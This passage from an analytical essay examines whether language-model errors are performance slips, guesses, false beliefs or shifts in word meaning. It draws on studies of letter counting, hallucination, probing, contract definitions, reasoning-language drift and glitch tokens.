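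Letter counting is the clearest case of this distinction in language models. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that the word may reach a model as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They think this is more like a limit on perception than a limit on thought. Similarly, a person who miscounts the letters on a distant sign may not see them clearly, but probably knows how to count.

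In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. This suggests that the counting is easy once the letters are separate, but R1 is a different model, so its success doesn't prove that V3 could count.

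Splitting a word into tokens doesn't make it impossible to count its letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of Ds in a word is the sum of the Ds in its tokens. If "DEEPSEEK" arrives as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", a model only has to learn that the first token contains one D and the others none, then add these up. The evidence on how much tokens matter is also mixed. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models and found almost no correlation between the number of tokens in a word and whether the models counted a letter correctly. The models made more errors with long words and with letters that occurred several times. But in *SyntaxBench* (2026), counts became less accurate as English words took up more tokens.

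In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why 12 fairly small models miscount letters. The models had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and they did little better than chance. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, and found the correct count in the early and middle layers. By copying activations from one prompt into another, they also found that some parts of the last layers made the correct count less likely. On this account, the models often had the right answer and then suppressed it, which is a clear performance failure.

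Not everyone accepts that models have a competence separate from their performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir's view that when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper itself suggests that competence lies in the probabilities a model gives to sentences, and performance in its replies to prompts. A model might give "The keys are here" a much higher probability than "The keys is here", but answer wrongly when a user asks which is grammatical. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) explains that such a question also tests the ability to make explicit judgments about grammar, which isn't part of knowing the grammar. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that models scored lower on tests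 that made more of these extra demands, with the largest difference for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing people's slips while treating every mistake by a model as a sign that it lacks an ability. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and excuse every mistake by a model. If we could blame any wrong answer on interference, no wrong answer would show that a model lacked an ability.

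### Kripke's problem about mistakes

Saul Kripke raised a deeper difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that until now you may have meant "quus" by "plus", where

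*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, so they can't show that you meant addition.

Kripke argues that you can't show you meant addition by saying you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Take a man who regularly forgets to carry, and so gives 53 as the sum of 28 and 35. If his dispositions alone determined what he meant by "plus", he would be correctly calculating some other function, for which 53 is the right answer. To say instead that he means addition and gets it wrong, we have to ignore his disposition to forget to carry. But our only reason for ignoring it is that it leads to wrong sums, and this assumes that he means addition, which is what we were trying to show.

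An interpreter who calls a model's answer a slip, including a slip in reasoning, makes a similar assumption about which of the model's dispositions determine what it means. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, discuss a theory on which a faulty inference is a performance error only if the right rule is already built into the system. On this theory, a mind can have a rule and rarely follow it, so counting right and wrong inferences doesn't settle whether it has the rule.

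Barman and colleagues propose looking at how a system fails. Someone who has learned to add should get gradually worse as the numbers get longer and memory runs short, whereas a system that has only learned patterns from its training examples should fail suddenly. The models they tested were almost perfect at adding numbers up to the length in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones, which is evidence that they hadn't learned addition in general. But a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display also fails suddenly when a sum needs nine digits, and we don't conclude that it was never adding, so we need to know what caused a sudden failure before we can interpret it.

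Kripke's own solution was that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which answers count as right. This resembles Burge's view that the patient means arthritis because of how other people use the word. Barman and colleagues object that a test only compares a model's answers with a fixed list of right ones, with no continuing practice of correction.

In practice, researchers avoid the problem by giving the model's words their ordinary meanings and asking whether it has the right answer stored. Right answers are useful evidence that it does, because they are hard to produce by accident. A model that answers "pentahedron" six times in a row when asked for a solid with five flat faces is unlikely to be guessing. If it later answers "pentagon", we only need to suppose that something went wrong. This reasoning assumes that the words don't have deviant meanings and doesn't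 refute Kripke's sceptic, but it gives researchers a way to look for slips.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

The pentahedron example comes from Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They gave three models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets. Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times with some randomness. Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as known if the model was right all six times and unknown if it was never right, and they left out the rest.

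They then asked the known questions again in four settings:

- In the truthful setting, the prompt told the model to be accurate.
- In the persona setting, an invented character asked for help with some hard questions.
- In the Alice-Bob setting, the prompt contained spelling mistakes and described a weak student who only needed to pass a test.
- In the snowballing setting, the prompt began with three questions and wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

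The table gives the percentage of known answers that came out wrong, from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

| Setting | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

Examples of wrong answers caused the most errors, but even a plain request for accuracy turned some right answers into wrong ones. One model had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when prompted to be truthful.

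Simhi and colleagues next tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to give "entirely factual and precise" answers. This corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and setting, but only 0.8 to 3.2 percent of the errors on unknown ones. The difference makes sense because the instruction can help a model use an answer it already has, but contains no facts about Greenland or geometry that could supply a missing one.

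The repair usually fixed only a minority of the slips. It also worked in the truthful setting, where the prompt already contained a similar instruction, and Simhi and colleagues report that other wordings worked just as well. The extra sentence may therefore have helped by changing the text around the question rather than by making the models more careful. All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current chatbots make slips.

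The experiment separates Carla from Anna and Ben, but its "unknown" group also mixes Anna's kind of error with Ben's. A model that gives six different wrong answers is probably guessing, like Ben, while one that gives the same wrong answer six times may have a false belief, like Anna.

### Slips made with confidence

A model can be confident in a slip, even though it knows the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ordinary-sounding requests for help. It measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and how much the answer's meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. In 9 to 43 percent of the errors on known questions, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as the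 version with 9 billion.

These confident errors also recurred more often than other errors. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompt groups. Of the Natural Questions items that produced a confident error in at least one group, an average of 13 to 41 percent did so in both, compared with 4 to 14 percent for randomly chosen errors. A model can therefore make the same slip repeatedly and with confidence, so neither confidence nor some repetition is enough to show a false belief.

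These errors may not all be slips. A model's six right answers all came from prompts in the same format, with three sample questions and answers before the real one. If the model then gives a confident wrong answer to several ordinary requests, it is unclear why the quiz format should show what it knows. Simhi and colleagues can reply that the model must have the information to produce the right answer at all. That is true, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the information outside the quiz. This is Kripke's problem again, since we have to decide which of the model's dispositions to take seriously.

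*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) excludes cases where a model is certain of a wrong answer "which it perceives as its true answer", and leaves them for later research. Its results therefore show that confident slips exist, but not how common false beliefs are.

### Facts that a model stores but can't produce

Research on larger models has found many errors on facts the models have stored. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested stored nearly all the facts but often couldn't produce them without reasoning. Even with reasoning, they failed on 11 to 12 percent.

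Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since the test for storing a fact was generous and the test for knowing it was strict. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it usually answered all four ordinary questions correctly, two asking for one half of the fact and two for the other. People who can answer in only one direction would fail this test too.

The pattern of failures is still hard to explain by ignorance. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-read Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-read. Without reasoning, it could recall 85 percent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63 percent of the rare ones. Most models also did worse when a question reversed the order of a fact, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. They could recognize answers they couldn't produce, as people often can.

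Reasoning was similarly selective. In models trained to reason, it recovered a much larger share of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly than of the facts they hadn't stored, of which it recovered only 5 to 20 percent. Giving a model the first token of the answer, as in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tended to fix the same failures as reasoning, although a first token can also make the answer easier to guess.

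Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the question had no significant effect on average performance, whereas Simhi and colleagues produced slips by changing the text before the question. Both results can be true, because a new wording can make some answers wrong and correct as many others, leaving the average unchanged. The two experiments also changed different parts of the prompt.

We should be careful about inferring what a model believes from what it stores. A student who thinks the Earth is 6,000 years old may still be able to complete her textbook's sentence about its real age. A model might complete a medical passage correctly because it has learned how such passages usually continue, yet rely on a falsehood when it advises patients. A wrong answer is more likely to be a slip if the model can also answer correctly when asked directly.

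### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model probably did not believe any of these dates, since it gave a different one each time.

Pretraining is part of the explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong when it has only been pretrained is at least about the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to give wrong dates for at least 20 percent of birthdays. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that we can estimate how many things we have yet to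 see from the number we have seen only once.

The proof holds even if the training text contains no errors. In that case, the model can't have learned a wrong birthday from that text. It has learned what birthdays look like and produces a plausible one.

A model could still say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, which is never less than 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined used this all-or-nothing grading. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore favor models that guess.

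Their solution is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 50 percent sure should expect to lose four points by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

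*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar idea in training and found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This supports the view that many wrong answers are guesses that a model can learn to withhold. A model with a false belief would be confident in its answer, so it would have less reason to withhold it.

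The line between guessing and believing isn't sharp. Kalai and colleagues describe a test-taker who assigns a probability to each possible answer, and someone can guess while thinking one answer more likely than the others. Ben may think there is a 40 percent chance that the capital is Sydney. He would clearly be guessing if he put the chance at 1 in 365, and he would clearly believe it at 99 percent, but there is no exact probability in between at which a guess becomes a belief.

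### What would show a false belief?

A false belief needs a source, and training text contains many false claims. Kalai and colleagues note that models have repeated errors from their training text, and that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Suppose hundreds of web pages sell creams for "arthritis of the thigh muscle", and a model learns from them that muscles can get arthritis. It would have learned a claim that people really make, unlike a model that invents a birthday.

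A model that holds a false belief should repeat the false claim when the question is reworded or follows a different conversation. It should also repeat the claim after reasoning, and when the user says it doesn't have to answer. If the model gives the correct answer once it has time to think, the error looks more like a slip.

Repeating an answer isn't enough to show a false belief, though. In the letter-counting experiment, the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" for nearly every word. Their answers hardly depended on the word, so it makes little sense to say that they had a separate false belief about the spelling of each one. In the same way, a model that gives 1 January as the birthday of everyone it knows nothing about is making a stock guess. By contrast, the model with the belief about arthritis should give a different answer when asked whether muscles can get cataracts.

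A belief also affects what else someone thinks and does. If we asked the three students to plan a trip to see Australia's parliament, Anna would book a flight to Sydney, Carla would book one to Canberra, and Ben would look up the city first. Likewise, a model that believes muscles can get arthritis should conclude that someone with healthy joints might still have the disease. If it can make medical appointments, it might send the man with the sore thigh to a joint specialist. People don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, so one missed inference would be weak evidence that the model lacks the belief. But if the claim about muscles made no difference to anything else the model wrote or did, there would be little reason to call it a belief.

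Smolin and Wilder tested a model's beliefs about a patient described in the prompt by checking whether several reports and decisions fit one degree of belief. These tests could be adapted to a misconception like this. If the answers agreed, that would be good evidence that the model relies on the claim.

Gottlieb and colleagues would doubt that the model is inferring anything. They suspect that if language models think at all, they think only by association, so that "arthritis" leads to "joint specialist" much as "salt" leads to "pepper". They distinguish the two by what changes the transition, since giving someone a reason can change an inference but not a mere association. An interpreter could test this by telling the model that the specialist doesn't treat muscles. If the model changed its recommendation but still held that the man had arthritis, that would suggest it was using the claim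 about arthritis as a premise. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the new sentence had only triggered a different association, but that reply becomes less convincing as the model responds correctly to more varied and unfamiliar reasons.

An error caused by association can be a false belief or a slip. Grzankowski and colleagues describe two experiments with people, one for each case. In the first, participants study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later report confidently that "sleep" was on the list. They have a false belief about the list because the other words made them think of sleep. In the second, people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most of them know that it was Noah, so their answer is a slip. A link between "arthritis" and "thigh" could lead a model to either kind of error. The cause of the error isn't enough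 to tell which kind it is without evidence about what else the model has stored and uses.

### Can probes find beliefs inside a model?

Researchers can also look for more direct evidence of whether a model treats its own statement as true by training probes on its internal activations. In the 2024 experiment, Simhi and colleagues trained simple probes to sort answers into correct answers, errors on known questions and errors on unknown questions. Chance would give 33 percent accuracy, and the probes were right about 50 percent of the time in most settings and 60 to 70 percent in the snowballing setting. The activations contain some information about the kind of error, but too little to classify a single answer reliably.

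In its later experiments, *HACK* found that a probe trained to detect slips in one setting was nearly as accurate in others, so it wasn't just recognizing a particular prompt. Probes also caught confident slips better than methods based on the model's certainty did, which means the activations contain information about errors that the model's apparent confidence doesn't reflect.

Simhi and colleagues also changed the activations while the model was answering, by adding the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known TriviaQA questions and 5 to 7 percent on unknown ones. Like the added instruction, the method works mainly where a right answer is available. It also shows that the activations can influence what the model writes, which a probe alone can't show.

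That limitation matters because a belief has to influence answers or decisions. A probe may find information that the rest of the model never uses, just as a doctor can read a person's age from an X-ray of the hand without supposing that the hand has beliefs about age. In the letter-counting models, the probes found the correct count, but the later layers counteracted it. Unless the models used that count in some answer or decision, it is more accurate to say that they computed it than that they believed it and failed to express it.

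A probe may also be tracking something that usually accompanies truth. Researchers train a probe on examples labeled right or wrong, and it learns whatever feature of the activations best separates them. That feature could be whether a statement is true, whether it is common in the training text, or whether experts tend to make it. On most general-knowledge questions, these features go together.

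Popular misconceptions are the most likely false beliefs, but a probe may not show whether a model believes them. Suppose a probe classifies "muscles can get arthritis" as true. The model may believe the claim, or the probe may only have detected that many people write it. To tell which, researchers would need to test the probe on other popular claims that the model consistently rejects. If the probe classified those as true as well, it would be measuring how familiar a claim is rather than whether the model believes it.

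## When does a wrong answer come from a different meaning?

A model can give a wrong answer because it gives a word a different meaning than the people it is dealing with do, even if it has the relevant facts right and makes no slip. Sometimes a document uses a word in a special sense and the model takes it in its public sense. A model might also use a word in a sense of its own, which is what deviant meaning requires. Special senses in documents are much easier to study because they are written down.

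### Words that a document redefines

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) discusses a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about unauthorized use of the Trademarks, so the contract doesn't require the distributor to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it was given the reporting clause without the definition, but got it right when it was given both.

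GPT-5.6-terra read "trademarks" in the ordinary way, and it was the contract that used the word unusually. The model's answer was still false, because the contract imposes no such duty. But the model may have no false beliefs about trademarks in general, and a lawyer who saw only that clause could easily make the same mistake. Wu and Xiao explain that writers leave out what they expect readers to know, and the person who drafted the clause expected readers to have the definitions.

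To measure how often models make this mistake, Wu and Xiao wrote four-option multiple-choice questions. Their most controlled set used a made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. It included common words with new meanings, invented words, and words with their usual meanings. The table gives the percentage of questions that two models got wrong without seeing the definitions.

| Class of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
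|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented words | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Words in their usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

The invented words did not cause the most errors, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. A likely explanation is that the model reads familiar words in their usual sense, while invented words have no usual sense to mislead it.

The GPT models usually apply a new definition correctly when they see one. Wu and Xiao also used 1,244 human-written questions that state a new meaning for a word in the prompt. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it only 63 percent of the time, so some of the DeepSeek models' errors may have another cause.

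### Stable and confident errors

DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 of the made-up vocabulary questions once by choosing its most probable answer, then ten more times with some randomness. The first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these, or 41 percent, all ten later answers repeated the same mistake. For common words with a new meaning, the share was 44 percent. On another 61 questions, all ten later answers were correct, so the first answer looks more like a slip. A majority vote among the ten later answers still left 62 percent of the original errors uncorrected.

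Wu and Xiao then tested whether the model's uncertainty could reveal its errors. They measured how often a wrong answer showed more uncertainty than a right one; chance would give 0.5. For common words with a new meaning, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.46. The same signals scored from 0.60 to 0.72 on the other two classes.

A false belief, like a misread word, should produce confident answers that a model repeats, so an interpreter can't use confidence and stability to tell the two apart. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 21 errors on words in their usual meaning and repeated 7 of them in all ten further answers, so stability isn't a sign of a mismatch in meaning either.

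Seeing what corrects the error is more informative. Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash either the source's definition of the term or the model's own explanation, which it had written without seeing the source.

| What the model saw | Accuracy (percent) | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 69.9 | – | – |
| Its own explanation | 70.8 | 86 | 79 |
| The source's definition | 96.6 | 209 | 6 |

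Some questions shared words with the definitions, which could have given away the answer. On 180 questions where a check found no such clue, the source's definition still raised accuracy from 61.7 to 91.1 percent. The model's own explanation lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 54.4 percent.

If a model had failed to use a meaning it knew, writing out that meaning should often have helped. The source's definition worked much better, which suggests that most of these errors came from missing information. This test would be less decisive for the chatbot that diagnosed arthritis in a thigh muscle. Definitions often contain facts, so telling it that arthritis affects only joints could correct either a false belief about the disease or an unusual use of the word.

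The results were less clear for real contracts. On 1,500 contract questions, definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7 to 84 percent. They corrected 163 wrong answers, about half of the original errors, but made 83 right answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, which the model didn't have. In one case, the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

Some supposed errors may also be correct answers, because a model drafted the answer keys. Two models checked 20 questions from each set, and both supported the key on 18 of the made-up vocabulary questions but only 13 of the contract questions. A researcher then reviewed 27 of the checked questions, mostly ones on which the models had disagreed. The source supported 10 keys, 3 questions were borderline, and 14 were defective or lacked enough support. One offered only the letters A to D as its options. Removing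 the 14 bad questions left the count of 93 repeated errors unchanged, but nobody has checked most of the other keys. The results for the made-up vocabulary are therefore more reliable than those for the contracts.

### Why rewarding answers leaves the reasoning free

An interpreter can use a document's definition to see exactly where the misunderstanding lies. If training has changed how a model uses words, the interpreter has no such definition to consult. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies how this might happen. Its term "language drift" refers to the strange and sometimes unreadable language that models develop in their chains of thought.

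Developers often train models to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR). The model writes some reasoning and an answer to a problem, and in the simplest version it earns 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Call the problem *x*, the reasoning *z* and the correct answer *y*. The model's expected reward on that problem is its probability of reaching *y* by any reasoning at all:

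*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ*<sub>z</sub>* *P*(*z* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

A model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether the text before it is clear English or gibberish. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, so it penalizes the model for departing from their wording.

Sullivan and Koller measure drift by comparing how likely people and the model are to write each combination of reasoning and answer. For one problem, the drift is

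Σ*<sub>z,y</sub>* *P*<sub>human</sub>(*z*, *y* | *x*) × ln [*P*<sub>human</sub>(*z*, *y* | *x*) / *P*<sub>model</sub>(*z*, *y* | *x*)],

where *y* now stands for any answer, right or wrong. They average this over the problems people pose. The result is zero if the model writes just as people do, and it grows without limit as the model becomes less and less likely to write something that a person might.

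They prove three theorems about this quantity:

- Training that rewards only final answers puts no upper limit on drift.
- Supervised fine-tuning does put a finite limit on drift, as long as the model gets no worse at matching its training examples.
- For any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher maximum reward.

The proof of the first theorem uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model's behavior into the original model never lowers the reward, but it increases the drift without limit. This shows that unlimited drift is compatible with the reward, but not that training usually produces it. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

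The third theorem's measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model can drift just by being right more often than people are. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that better reasoning needs stranger language. Suppose people solve a problem 90 percent of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the same words but gives the wrong answer only once in a thousand attempts. Its drift is about 0.37. If it is wrong only once in a million attempts, with the same reasoning, its drift rises to about 1.06. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers.

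Their experiments give more direct evidence about the wording. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on mathematical word problems, five times with RLVR and five times with supervised training. They then cut off each piece of reasoning at several points and had three other models guess the final answer without seeing the problem. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder for the other models to follow after RLVR than after supervised training, but Qwen's showed almost no difference.

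Before training, Qwen could already solve many more of the problems than Llama or Gemma could. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, although three small models and one set of problems are a narrow basis for that conclusion. Llama and Gemma models from separate RLVR runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs, so if their language had changed, it hadn't changed in the same way each time.

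### What does "the cost of the dog" mean?

In one of the problems, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 but gives new customers 30 percent off. The problem asks how much the grooming costs. After RLVR, a Llama model wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100, that the discount was $30, and that the cost of the dog after the discount was $70, although the problem doesn't give a price for the dog. It then correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70.

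Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the model's words refer to. On that reading, "the cost of the dog" means what the groomer charges for the dog, and all the model's statements are true. The principle of charity favors this interpretation, and the usage is fairly ordinary, since someone leaving the groomer's might say, "The dog came to $70." But the model could also have written "dog" where it should have written "grooming", much as a speaker may produce a malapropism. A single example isn't enough to tell which happened.

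Sullivan and Koller also give a general argument. Suppose a model learns to solve problems that people usually get wrong, but still writes the reasoning that people would write. Its incorrect reasoning will then be followed by correct answers. They conclude that the meaning of the reasoning must have changed. This follows only if the reasoning produced the answers. If the model found the answers another way, its reasoning could have its ordinary meaning and simply be wrong.

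They tested this rival explanation on their own models. First, they gave each model more and more of its reasoning and measured how likely it was to give its final answer. In nearly all cases the probability rose as the model received more of the text, so the model hadn't settled on the answer at the start. Second, they replaced the reasoning with a passage of similar length about a different problem. The original answer became less likely for every model, and in one of the Llama runs its probability fell by an average of 69 percentage points.

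These tests are good evidence that the models use what they write, but they don't show that the models use the *words*, because reasoning about another problem also contains different numbers. In the grooming example, a model could rely on the 100, the 30 and the 70 without the word "dog" making any difference.

Another of Sullivan and Koller's examples makes this quite plausible. Lily has made 50 friends, Amy has made 20 more than Lily, and the question is how many they have together. After RLVR, a Gemma model wrote that Amy's total friends were 20 + 50 = 70, Lily's total friends were 50 + 50 = 100, and together they had 100 + 20 = 120. The answer is correct, and 50 + 50 + 20 is a sensible way to reach it. But to make the statement about Lily true, an interpreter would have to give "total friends" a different meaning from the one it had in the statement about Amy. A simpler explanation is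 that the model did a valid sum and labeled one step badly.

After supervised training, a model can also reason incorrectly before giving a correct answer. On a problem about a traffic jam, a Gemma model wrote 10 − 15 = 5, then 15 − 15 = 5, and gave the correct answer, 5. It would be absurd to infer that the minus sign had acquired a new meaning that made both equations true.

A Llama model's answer to a problem about jewels is a better candidate for a deviant meaning. Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the model wrote this as 2 − 25 = 23. It may have followed the number order in the English phrase "2 fewer than 25". An interpreter could describe the notation with a simple rule if the model did this whenever a problem contained this kind of phrase, but the reversal would look like a slip if it happened only occasionally.

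Researchers could test the grooming example in a similar way by giving the model a problem that states both the price of the dog and the price of the grooming. A model that uses "the cost of the dog" to mean the groomer's charge should still do so. They could also replace "dog" with "leash" in the model's reasoning without changing the numbers. If the answer stayed the same, the phrase probably played no part in producing it, and there would be little reason to give the phrase a special meaning.

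Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 paper by Jose, who found that removing unreadable passages from reasoning models' chains of thought considerably harmed their performance, so text that looks like nonsense can be useful to a model. But a passage might help only by giving the model more steps of computation before it answers, whatever words it contains. Sullivan and Koller's test with swapped reasoning counts against this explanation for their own small models, but they didn't run that test on the models Jose studied.

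### New words and their synonyms

Deliberately giving a model a new word is a clearer way to study the model's own meanings. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a small Gemma model. A model represents each word or token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, or embedding. The researchers trained only the new words' embeddings and left the rest of the model unchanged.

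In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma on examples that used a new word to request an answer and then gave a one-sentence reply. Gemma learned to give such replies when it saw the word. When asked for synonyms of the word, it suggested "lack", among others. The researchers tested this synonym by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary requests. Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median length of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma reduced the recipe to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

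Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on models. The effect is real, but it doesn't show that "lack" means "brief" to these models. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it. To show that the word has a deviant meaning, researchers would need to find the same sense in other sentences, such as one about a lack of money.

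Most of the single-word synonyms had much weaker effects. Hewitt and colleagues measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behavior to the behavior in the training examples. Across seven kinds of behavior, the new words covered an average of 92 percent of the distance, but even the best synonyms covered only 39 percent. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer, for instance, produced a quarter of the intended increase in flattery. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, covered 83 percent. So a model can often describe what a new word makes it do, though not well with a single synonym.

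Some of the model's synonyms for a new word may reflect how training began more than what the model learned. The researchers started each new word from the embedding of an existing one, and they used "single" for a word meant to make the model say "like" more often. The model's suggested synonyms included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which covered more than 5 percent of the distance. The new word itself worked very well, so its effect on the model's answers is better evidence of its meaning than the synonyms are.

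### Strings that models misread

Some strange answers occur because the model misreads a word, rather than giving it a special meaning. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave oddly. Commenters on the post traced several of these to the usernames of people who had posted huge numbers of messages on a Reddit forum for counting upwards. The names were apparently common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent in the text used to train the model, so the model had tokens for them but had learned almost nothing about them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls such tokens "under-trained", though most people call them glitch tokens.

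In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models. One was "TheNitrome". OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 could answer a question about the game studio Nitrome, but wrote about curry when the name appeared as this single token.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists. It describes a model that correctly identified "fort awesome" as an icon library but took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts. Across ten models, an average of 14.9 percent of the vocabulary failed at least one of three tests, in which the model had to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. That figure overstates how often models misread words, since a model may understand a word and still miscount its letters.

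Tang and colleagues fixed 85 percent of the failures by splitting the troublesome strings into different tokens, without changing the model. This suggests that the model often contained the necessary knowledge but couldn't use it because of how the strings were originally split. These errors are therefore usually performance failures, similar to a person mishearing a name.

One comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's post describes a possible exception. The commenter found that ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames from the counting forum as numbers, and suggested that this was because the names appeared mostly among numbers in its training text. If this one user's guess is right, the model learned a deviant meaning for the names from ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

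### Contents that no human word expresses

An interpreter who suspects a deviant meaning usually tries to state it in other words, for example by saying that "the cost of the dog" means the groomer's charge. Cappelen and Dever consider whether an AI system's outputs might have contents that no human word expresses. They call these "alien contents" and describe their discussion as speculative.

Their main example is a system that searches for the cause of falling lifespans in a community. It examines medical records, weather, crime reports and much else, and picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The common factor might be an unknown disease, which we could name. But it might be a category that cuts across our ideas of disease, weather and violence, so we wouldn't know what to look for.

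A system could express such a category in familiar words, such as "Lucie is high risk." Cappelen and Dever argue that the words may not have their usual English meaning, because the system may be using them for a distinction of its own. If Lucie isn't at high risk in our sense, an interpreter might attribute a false belief to the system when it had correctly applied a category we lack.

Cappelen and Dever cite a study as tentative evidence of alien contents. The study used GPT-4 to describe what activated individual units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One description was "truth, skin, or sun", and GPT-4 explained only a small fraction of the units well. This evidence is weak because a single unit may respond to several ordinary things, and a concept may be spread over many units. Cappelen and Dever mention the first possibility themselves and say that the results don't establish that alien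 contents exist.

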